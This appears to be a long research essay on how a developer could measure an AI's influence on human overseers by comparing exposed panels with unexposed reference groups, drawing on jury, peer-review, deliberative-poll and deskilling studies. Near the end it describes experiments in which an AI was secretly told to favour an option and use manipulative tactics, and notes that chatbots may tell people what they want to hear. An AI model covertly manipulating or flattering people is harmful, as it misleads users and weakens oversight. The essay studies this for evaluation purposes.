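Giving both groups equal hours is the simplest rule, but an AI can convey far more in an hour than a person can. The human debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, from roughly 14 to roughly 10. With equal hours, part of any gap between the groups on the housing panel may exist simply because the exposed group heard more.

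The developer could instead let both groups see the same number of considerations. If the housing panel sees three times as many per week as the reference group, judging by those claim counts, the reference group needs six weeks instead of two. But thirty-seven claims may include the same point in several forms, and some will be false. Counting only distinct, accurate and relevant considerations would be fairer, but whoever counts them would have to judge relevance, which is part of what the panel disagrees about.

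An easier way to equalise the considerations is to slow the AI down. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. A panel that hears 12 claims an hour has five minutes for each, while one that hears 37 has less than two. Slowing the AI would give overseers more time to raise doubts, but it would also delay anything useful the AI had to say.

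The third option is to let the reference group continue until its members think they have finished. This suits Christiano's idea of deliberation at a human pace, and gives slow thinkers more time. But people may stop because they are bored, and a group that has missed an important point may feel just as finished as one that has found it. The exposed panel would need the same freedom, or the comparison would favour whichever group had longer. The wait could also be very long if people rarely discover the decisive reason independently, and each extra week makes it more likely that the AI's arguments will reach the reference group from outside.

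### Keeping the group unexposed

The most obvious way for the AI's influence to reach the unexposed group is through colleagues who use it. If the developer randomly splits one housing department, the two halves will talk to each other. Medical researchers who face this problem often assign whole clinics to a treatment instead of individual patients. The developer could similarly assign whole departments in different cities, giving the AI to half of them. This provides less independent evidence because people in one city share managers and newspapers, so two hundred officials in ten departments may provide little more evidence than ten separate people would.

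News and online discussion are harder to control. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Search engines also show AI-generated answers in their results, as Wu and colleagues note, so an official who looks up rents in another city may read an AI's summary without having asked for one. To prevent this, the developer would have to ban ordinary web searches and provide a library of sources instead. If both groups can use the library, the reference group is at least not at a disadvantage.

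People may also use AI when told not to. In a 2023 study of crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent used AI to summarise a text when no rule forbade it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that figure by about half. AI use is much more widespread now, so the rate could be higher in an online reference group recruited today.

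Secret use makes an AI's influence look smaller than it is. If a share c of the reference group consults an AI and moves as far as the exposed panel does, then

measured gap = (1 − c) × true gap.

If the true gap is 35 points, the developer would measure about 30 if 15 per cent of the unexposed group cheat by using AI, and 24.5 if 30 per cent do. The developer could correct for this if it knew c, the share who cheat, but people have an obvious reason not to admit to cheating. Supervised rooms without phones would help in a study lasting an afternoon. A two-week study would require isolating participants like a sequestered jury, and people who agreed to that might be unusual in other ways.

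The same difficulty affects a group of people who do not use AI. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 58 per cent of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10 per cent of those aged 65 or over. About half of graduates had used it, but only 18 per cent of people with no education beyond high school. A reference group of people who don't use AI would therefore be older and less educated than the panel, and both differences could easily affect opinions about housing. The developer could give more weight to the young graduates, but those who avoid AI may differ from other young graduates. They may distrust new technology, for instance, and be slower to change their minds about other things.

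Drawing both groups from the same pool of AI users makes them comparable. Their earlier AI use doesn't count as exposure, because exposure covers only the question being judged. All 304 participants in the experiment on detail and tone had used AI before, and random assignment still let the researchers compare one kind of answer with another.

However, the comparison cannot detect any influence that both groups share. Suppose a year of casual conversations with chatbots has already raised support for taller blocks from 15 to 30 per cent throughout the city. Both groups start at 30 per cent, so the subtraction removes the 15 points that the chatbots added. The test measures only the further effect of the panel's two weeks with its own AI.

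### Why exposed people cannot simply go back

A developer with few suitable people may want to use former panel members in later reference groups, but they should not serve again on the same question, because the AI's effect can last for months. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, which is small but still detectable.

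For a new question, the worry is instead that working with an AI may change how well people think without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after.

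Busier doctors or a different mix of patients may explain some of the fall, even though the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled.

This example shows how the choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. The AI seems to add 2.9 points when that rate is compared with unaided examinations in the same months. But the rate is 3.1 points lower than in unaided examinations before the AI arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of such systems, because doctors in the trials' "unaided" groups had also been using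 AI.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
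|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided performance had changed significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. But some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, and doctors gain experience over time, which could hide a loss.

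*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one Japanese centre where half the rooms had AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

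Finding growths on a screen is also quite different from judging a housing policy. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning more directly. Participants solved fraction problems, some with an AI that already had the answers, and then did three more problems without it. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped more of them, while people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent. But that experiment had removed more weak participants from the group without AI. A second experiment corrected this and found a smaller difference, 71 per cent against 77, and no significant difference in skipping.

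How well people later solved problems seemed to depend on how they had used the AI. In the second experiment, those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a former overseer who used to ask an AI for objections to a draft may be a better choice for a reference group than one who asked it for the verdict.

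If former AI users do give up sooner, they are more likely to miss a clause that the AI pointed out to the panel. The gap between the groups then grows, and the developer may mistake the reference group's weakness for the AI's effect on the panel. Secret AI use in the reference group shrinks the gap, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. It would help to test each person's unaided judgment on standard cases before they first work with an AI, and again before they join a reference group. The Polish researchers could detect the fall only because the centres had records from before they started using AI.

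### What blind verification can and cannot offer

Forensic laboratories have a related problem when one examiner checks another's work. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and other examiners who knew of the match confirmed it. In *blind verification*, the second examiner does not know what the first one decided.

In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues showed that such knowledge can change examiners' verdicts. They gave five experienced examiners a pair of prints that each had declared a match years earlier, but told them it was the pair from the Mayfield case. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original judgment. Five people are too few to show how common such changes are, and the Mayfield error was a very strong hint that the prints did not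 match.

In a larger 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. They declared a false match in 0.1 per cent of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5 per cent of comparisons between prints from the same person. No two examiners made the same false match, so a blind second examiner would have caught all of those errors. A second examiner would also have caught most of the wrongly excluded matches.

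The developer can easily copy part of this by not telling the reference group what the panel decided. Someone who hears that approval has jumped to 70 per cent may follow the majority or react against it. The third party who checks the facts and the officer who presents the arguments should not know the verdict either, because they could unintentionally favour it.

Blind verification also sets a more realistic standard than complete isolation. A fingerprint examiner must not know a colleague's conclusion about the pair of prints being checked, but the two may have discussed other cases for twenty years. Members of a reference group could likewise use AI in their daily lives, as long as they don't use it on the housing draft. But a second opinion catches only the mistakes the second person does not share. Fingerprint examiners rarely make the same false match, whereas people who have consulted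 the same few AI systems for years may well have picked up the same mistaken ideas about housing.

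## How far separate groups agree when no AI is involved

Suppose 70 per cent of the exposed panel approve the housing draft, against 50 per cent of the reference group. The 20-point gap means little until the developer knows the baseline divergence, which is how far apart groups finish without AI. If unaided groups usually finish within 3 points of each other, the AI probably made a difference. If they often finish 25 points apart, the AI may have had no effect.

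Two groups will differ even if their members don't influence each other. If a city is evenly split and the developer draws two groups of 25 people at random, their approval rates will differ by about 11 percentage points on average, by chance. Discussion can shrink that difference by leading both groups to the same answer, or widen it by leading them to different answers.

Separate groups agree most when a question has a definite answer that trained people can see. For example, the fingerprint examiners Ulery and colleagues tested almost never declared a false match. Overseers face few questions like that, so expert committees, juries and citizens' panels are better guides to how far separate groups of overseers would agree.

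### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, both times before ChatGPT existed. On each committee, a few expert reviewers scored and discussed each paper, and an area chair recommended a decision. The task resembles oversight because specialists read a long technical document and approve or reject it.

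Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and looked back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, in which the committees did not know that another committee had the same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
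| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both had accepted papers by lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The two committees agreed on 77 per cent of papers, but most papers are rejected, so two committees can easily agree on a rejection by chance. In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7 per cent of papers. If both had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent, of papers. They actually disagreed on 23 per cent, about a third less, and half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again.

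These figures slightly overstate agreement. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent of papers. But some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have increased disagreement.

Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16.0 per cent if agreement includes papers that one committee narrowly accepted and the other rejected, and papers that one narrowly rejected and the other accepted. When the organizers showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews, they called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of responses, supported their own committee's decision in 45 per cent and preferred the other committee's decision in 7 per cent. But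 on 24 papers, both committees were internally unanimous and reached opposite decisions, so a reference group whose members all agree may still disagree with another group.

In some cases one committee found a decisive fault that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work, even though both were made up of experts with the same paper and the same deadline. This is an effect of the discovery rate among people with no AI.

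Discussion did little to bring the committees closer together. The correlation between their average scores rose from 0.575 to 0.586. But discussion does seem to bring members of the same committee closer. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) cites a study of another conference, ICLR, where disagreement among a paper's reviewers fell by about 9 to 10 per cent after the authors replied.

Huang also estimated how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, using 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025. Huang separated each paper's quality from the reviewers' noise, then simulated two new committees for each paper. They disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no clear trend over the years. Committees of two reviewers disagreed on 23 to 30 per cent, so adding reviewers reduces disagreement somewhat.

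These estimates are probably too low. With four reviewers per committee, the method predicted 21.9 per cent disagreement for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, but the true figure was 26.6 per cent. One reason is that the model cannot separate agreement due to a paper's quality from agreement due to discussion among reviewers. A developer who estimated baseline divergence from the spread of opinion inside a single reference group would underestimate it for the same reason.

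The later ICLR years are also less certain evidence of how reviewers judge papers without AI. Huang cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified about 11 per cent of the review text at ICLR in 2024. The two NeurIPS experiments may so be hard to replace as measurements of unaided expert judgment.

Individual reviewers agree less than committees do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a different reviewer put them in the same order 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.586 between the NeurIPS committees means they would put two papers in the same order about 70 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the conferences differ. Still, a committee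 of about four seems to remove some of the noise in individual scores but leave much of it.

To find out where the noise comes from, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, the other two parts each accounted for half of the variation. They see no reason to eliminate personal opinion, since two committees that both favoured papers with long reference lists would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

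Agreement was lowest on the choices that called for the most judgment. In 2021, one set of committees selected 29 papers for talks or other special prominence and the set paired with it selected 25, with only 3 in common. One set flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, again with 3 in common. A developer whose overseers look for ethical problems should therefore expect much more disagreement than the overall figure of 23 per cent.

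### One murder trial, 69 juries

Two committees judged each NeurIPS paper. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed the same trial to 69 juries, which gives a fuller picture of how verdicts vary between groups. *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (Saltzburg, 1985), a review of the book, reprints its main results.

The researchers recruited people who had reported for jury service in three Massachusetts counties. Juries of 12 watched a filmed re-enactment of the real trial of a man who had stabbed another man outside a bar and claimed self-defence. The jurors could choose between first-degree murder (planned), second-degree murder (malicious but unplanned), manslaughter (in the heat of the moment) and acquittal. Each juror wrote down a private verdict before the discussion began.

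| Verdict | Jurors before discussion | Juries after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | 22% | 9% |
| Second-degree murder | 24% | 57% |
| Manslaughter | 31% | 29% |
| Not guilty | 9% | 0% |
| Undecided, or no verdict | 14% | 6% |

Two randomly chosen jurors would have given the same answer about 23 per cent of the time before discussion, compared with about 41 per cent for two randomly chosen juries after it. Discussion brought the juries closer than their members had been, but two juries with identical evidence were still more likely to differ than to agree.

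The same juries agreed closely on the simpler question of guilt. All 65 that reached a verdict found the defendant guilty of something. With the four deadlocked juries counted as a separate outcome, 89 per cent of jury pairs agreed. A developer could similarly find that nearly all reference groups think the housing draft needs changes but disagree about which ones.

It is less clear that the evidence produced the agreement. Before deliberating, jurors most often chose manslaughter, yet most juries ended with second-degree murder. Saltzburg thinks a reasonable jury could have reached any of the four verdicts, and suggests that unanimous juries may settle on second-degree murder as a compromise. Different groups may therefore reach the same verdict because they compromise in the same way.

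The voting rule may matter too. A third of the juries had to be unanimous, while the others needed ten votes or eight. None of the 23 unanimous juries returned a verdict of first-degree murder, but 6 of the other 46 did. Part of this difference was luck, because the juries that needed ten votes included more people who favoured first-degree murder from the start. But even among juries that began with four to six such members, none of the five that had to be unanimous convicted on that charge, while four of the ten that needed ten votes did. If the exposed panel decides by majority and the reference group by consensus, the rule alone could produce a gap between their verdicts.

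Real trials include many clearer cases. For a study published in 1966, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided cases that juries had tried in their courtrooms. *Jury Research in America* reports that judge and jury agreed in about 78 per cent of cases, with almost the same rate in civil and criminal trials. The study compared a group with one trained individual who heard the same evidence, so it is weaker evidence of how two juries would differ.

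### When the verdict is a sum of money

Discussion can also drive groups further apart. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied over 3,000 people in more than 500 mock juries that considered how severely to punish companies for causing injuries. People first gave their own judgments and then agreed on one as a jury.

When the juries rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower. When they set an award in dollars, the jury's figure was typically higher than the median of the figures its members had chosen beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. Awards were already erratic when individuals set them, and discussion made them more so.

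A likely reason is that a dollar award has no natural upper limit. Two juries may be equally angry at a company but not share an idea of what sum expresses that anger, so each adopts whatever figure its discussion happens to produce. On the housing question, reference groups would probably differ more about how much compensation evicted tenants should receive than about whether the draft offers enough.

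The upward shift also shows that verdicts can change greatly in one direction without AI. However, these were mock juries with no real money at stake, and Exxon, which was fighting a huge punitive award over an oil spill, paid for much of this line of research.

### Running the same society several times

In a discussion, people hear one another's reasons and learn one another's views. Two sets of experiments isolated the effect of learning others' views by showing people only what others had chosen.

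For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website in the mid-2000s where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with no downloads.

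A song's share of downloads varied more between these worlds than between groups of people who had chosen independently. It varied even more when the researchers ranked the songs by popularity, which made earlier choices more noticeable. Judged by the independent visitors' choices, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

A simple model shows how early chance differences can grow. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and every newcomer picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first newcomer is equally likely to pick either song. The chosen song then leads by two to one, so the second newcomer has a two-in-three chance of picking it. After 1,000 newcomers, a song is as likely to have 5 per cent of the downloads as 50 or 95, and its share will differ between two separate worlds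 by about 33 percentage points on average. If the newcomers ignored the counts and chose at random, the average difference would be only about 2 points. Real visitors also listened to the songs, which limits the effect of chance.

The early lead can also be created deliberately. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking that visitors saw. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs tended to recover.

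*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the same design to political opinions. In the first experiment, 2,271 Americans said whether they agreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. The researchers assigned them to ten worlds. In eight of these, each statement appeared in blue if the Democrats who had already answered were more likely to agree with it, and in red if the Republicans were. In the other two, nobody could see what others thought.

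Without influence, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on any issue. With influence, they took opposing sides, but which party took which side varied between worlds. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For any two of the eight worlds, there was a 49 per cent chance that the parties had swapped sides on an issue.

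The first ten people to answer in a world largely shaped the later answers there. The party difference among them correlated at 0.67 with the difference among everyone who came later in that world. The party difference in the worlds without influence, which reflects what people thought of the issue itself, correlated with that later difference at only 0.18. Squaring these correlations means that the first ten people could account for about 45 per cent of the variation in the later difference, and the issue itself for about 3 per cent.

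Anyone who saw only one of these worlds would have seen two parties with firm and apparently principled positions. But Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few settled views, whereas most people in a housing department already have opinions about tall buildings. The participants also exchanged no reasons. Doing so might help a group correct an accidental start, although Macy and colleagues expect that a live chat would have increased the pressure to conform.

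Huang cites a large randomized trial of peer review by Stelmakh and colleagues, which found no evidence that the reviewer who opens the discussion has an outsized effect on the outcome. This may be because reviewers have already written their own assessments by then. If so, asking every member of a reference group for a private verdict before discussion starts may limit the first speaker's influence as well as provide a starting measurement.

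### Deliberative polls in different places

In a *deliberative poll*, a representative sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small moderated groups, question experts, and then answer the same survey again. This is close to what a reference group would do. The most useful test would be to ask several separate samples the same question and compare how far each one moved.

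Eight Texas electricity companies provided a partial test of how far separate groups agree without AI. Between 1996 and 1998, each held a deliberative poll of its own customers about how to meet future demand. Averaged over the eight polls, the share of customers who would pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four-fifths. But the average doesn't show how much the results differed from place to place. The polls also had a common design, so groups elsewhere with different organizers and briefing material might have diverged more.

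*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compares two much larger polls on different topics. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed how to govern online virtual worlds. In 2023, 1,529 people in four countries discussed generative AI. Control groups answered both surveys but received no briefing and did not take part in the discussions.

Goyal and colleagues looked at whether people kept their positions relative to one another. Take every pair of participants and check whether the one who was more in favour of a proposal before the event was still more in favour afterwards. The measure is

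τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

If everyone moves two points towards approval, τ is 1, because their order stays the same. For a typical question in 2022, τ was 0.248 among people who deliberated and 0.296 in the control group. In 2023 it was 0.327 and 0.385. People who deliberated changed order more than the control group on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023, so the two polls agree very well on this.

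The 2022 and 2023 polls differ more on whether discussion brings people's opinions together. Opinions became more spread out after deliberation on 39 per cent of the questions in 2022, but on only 9 per cent in 2023. The topics, countries and questions all changed between the polls, and any of them could explain the difference.

In the control groups, τ between the two surveys was 0.296, which means that about 35 per cent of pairs changed order, though these people had neither read the briefing nor discussed anything. Some of the divergence between reference groups will therefore come from individuals who would answer differently on another day. A developer can measure this easily by asking a few people the same question twice.

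A third event shows that opinion can change by different amounts in rooms with the same agenda. In 2021, 617 people from American colleges and universities discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 room sessions. Goyal and colleagues used an AI to score each of 6,232 statements as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). When the average statement in one room was half a point more supportive than in another, opinion in the more supportive room moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a 0 to 10 scale. Among people who said nothing about the proposal, the difference was still about 0.6 points.

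The effect was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples, but new points made no measurable difference. The study cannot show that the talk caused the shifts, because the briefing may already have persuaded the people who spoke in favour of a proposal. Still, the result fits the possibility that two housing groups with identical annexes could reach different verdicts because one has a few more articulate supporters of tall blocks.

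### Whether expertise and reflection remove order effects

A developer might hope to avoid such accidents by recruiting people who reason about values for a living and giving them time to think. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order of moral problems affects professional philosophers less than it affects other people.

In the best-known of these problems, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly than people who consider the diverting case first.

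Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which moral problems were presented affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of two comparison groups. The problems concerned harm as a means or as a side effect, acts and omissions, and whether luck affects blame. Order also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

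Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to make people reflect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*. They used trolley problems and a problem about a deadly disease, in which a programme that will save 200 of 600 people sounds better than one under which 400 will die, though the outcomes are the same. The wording changed philosophers' answers as much as those of other academics. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the problem and other ways to describe it, but this did not reduce the effects of wording or order. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that the order effects held even among philosophers who knew the cases or claimed expertise in them, and that later studies have confirmed the findings.

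A short delay in a questionnaire is very different from two weeks of discussion, in which someone who had read the annexes in another order might point out the inconsistency. The experiments also tested individuals, and in a reference group order effects can roughly cancel out if half the members read about rents first and half read about evictions first. If everyone reads about rents first, they all lean the same way, and adding more people will not correct this.

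### What an oversight team can do about the baseline

A few groups may be enough when experts answer a checkable question, such as whether two fingerprints match. Questions about ethics, emphasis or amounts of money need more groups, because unaided groups differed most on those. The developer should not use a baseline from one kind of question for another. If the panel has to identify ethical problems in the housing draft, the developer should measure how far reference groups differ at that task.

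Larger groups help less than one might expect once their members influence each other. If n is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts of two members of the same group, the typical difference between two groups is larger than chance alone would produce by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For two groups of 25 in an evenly split city, chance alone gives a difference of about 11 points. If discussion produces a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts within each group, the difference rises to about 21 points. With 100 people in each group, chance alone gives less than 6 points, but the same correlation raises that to about 19. Dividing each set of 100 people into four groups that never meet, then comparing the two sets' averages, reduces the difference to about 10.

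Several small reference groups are therefore better than one large one. Having more groups also helps the developer estimate how much their verdicts typically differ. Two groups provide only one difference, which may be small by luck, whereas nine would let the developer estimate the typical spread to within about 25 per cent. The exposed overseers should also work in several separate groups, because a single panel might have drifted even without the AI. Each group should use the same voting rule, and its members should read the material in different orders.

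The developer should keep the private verdicts that people give before and after discussion, as well as the group's decision. If two reference groups differ mainly because their members started with different verdicts, better sampling will help. If they start out alike and end up far apart, the discussions caused much of the divergence, and the developer can look at what people said in each discussion.

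## What experiments comparing AI-influenced and AI-free opinion change have found

Some published experiments make part of the matched comparison. They compare people who talked to an AI with people who deliberated together, read a set of cards or judged the same documents alone. Some of them use questions with known answers, so the researchers could check whether people who changed their minds had moved towards the correct answer.

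### Ten minutes with an AI, or a deliberative poll

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closest to the full test by using deliberative polls as its reference. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. Hewitt and colleagues chose them as a standard because people who disagree about taxes, for example, can still agree that balanced briefing and discussion are a fair way to change someone's mind about taxes.

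*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses data from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered taxes, benefits, climate policy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. The researchers selected 65 proposals, listed in the supplement, including paying every adult $1,000 a month and making chatbots inoffensive by default. They left out issues such as immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

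The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the AI, which had no instruction to persuade them. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after their conversation. Conversations about the topic lasted ten minutes on average, with 6.6 messages from the participant.

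For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after talking to the AI with the average change in the deliberative poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both American policy (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01), but not in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

However, the AI conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions, which measures their spread, rose by 0.11 points on the policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas it had fallen by about 0.13 in the polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

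Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the AI may have told people what they wanted to hear, whereas participants in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them. The study did not test this explanation. The spread of opinions also did not rise significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07), so some of the rise may come from people answering the same questions twice. Still, a comparison of averages could miss the effect of an AI that pushed the two sides further apart.

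### What the association supports

The results are some evidence that ordinary chatbots not told to persuade do not usually push people in the opposite direction from careful discussion. They do not show how strong the similarity is, because a p-value only measures how surprising the data would be if there were no association.

Even a perfect correlation could hide a serious problem. Let dᵢ be the average shift on proposal i in the polls, and aᵢ the average shift after talking to the AI. If the AI adds the same amount, c, to every shift, then

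aᵢ = dᵢ + c,

and the correlation between the two sets of shifts is exactly 1, however large c is. Suppose reference groups judge 20 housing drafts, and their approval changes by anything from −10 to +30 points. If an AI adds 25 points to every draft, the correlation will be perfect, and some bad drafts may now pass. The developer can find this by averaging aᵢ − dᵢ over all the drafts, which gives c. The correlation would also be perfect if the AI tripled every change, so the developer needs to compare the sizes of the shifts as well.

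The ten-minute AI chat was much shorter than a deliberative poll and came without briefing papers or a panel of experts. If the shifts in opinion had differed, it would have been unclear whether the AI had misled people or the chat was too short. The similarity is more informative because it appeared despite these differences, but it could mean only that the AI repeated the best-known arguments for each proposal.

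The control group answered the survey twice and chatted with an AI about travel in between, so it shows what happens when people chat with an AI and see the questions again. Because its members had no reason to think about the issue, the comparison does not establish Hewitt and colleagues' conclusion that discussing the issue, rather than thinking about it independently, caused the changes. Testing independent reflection would have required another group to spend ten minutes reading about the proposals or listing arguments on each side, without AI. If that group had moved in the same direction as the people who discussed the issue with the AI, the AI would have contributed little.

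There was also only one poll for each set of questions. Each poll involved hundreds of people in many small groups, so one unusually articulate speaker would have had little effect on the average. But everyone in a poll read the same briefing papers, and experts had to decide what to put in them. Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that they have to assume another random sample would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way.

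Hewitt and colleagues don't treat a perfect match with a deliberative poll as the goal, and they advise developers not to train AI systems to produce one. An AI could move people in the same direction as the poll by using faulty arguments or leaving out relevant information. It could also improve on the poll, for example by supplying a fact that the briefing papers omitted. They therefore recommend investigating each large difference individually, with particular concern for any that benefits the company that made the AI. That concern is relevant to their own data because half of the topics were about how chatbots should behave.

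The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although users rated their conversations with them differently. DeepSeek's model scored well for accuracy and enjoyment, while GPT-5 scored lower on most measures. This is another reason not to judge an AI's influence by overseers' impressions of it. Because the effects were so similar, a developer who compares overseers using two different models may find no difference between them, even if both models are shifting opinion in the same direction.

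To make the method cheaper, Dale and colleagues plan to test new models on simulated users and run an experiment with people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. The simulated users would replace only the people who talk to the AI, so the reference would still be people who deliberate without it. That avoids part of Dai's worry about automatic filters, but the check would miss an AI whose influence the simulated users fail to reproduce.

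### An AI with a hidden goal, or a set of cards

The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues included a control group that considered the question without AI. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. About a third, the control group, turned over information cards. The others exchanged at least five messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one option. For half of them, the instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, the instructions told it not to deceive people or make things up.

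The researchers counted how many people switched to the favoured side, and how many who already leaned that way moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. They also gave people chances to act on their opinions. For example, people in the policy experiments could sign a petition or donate part of their payment. The organisations were fictional, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

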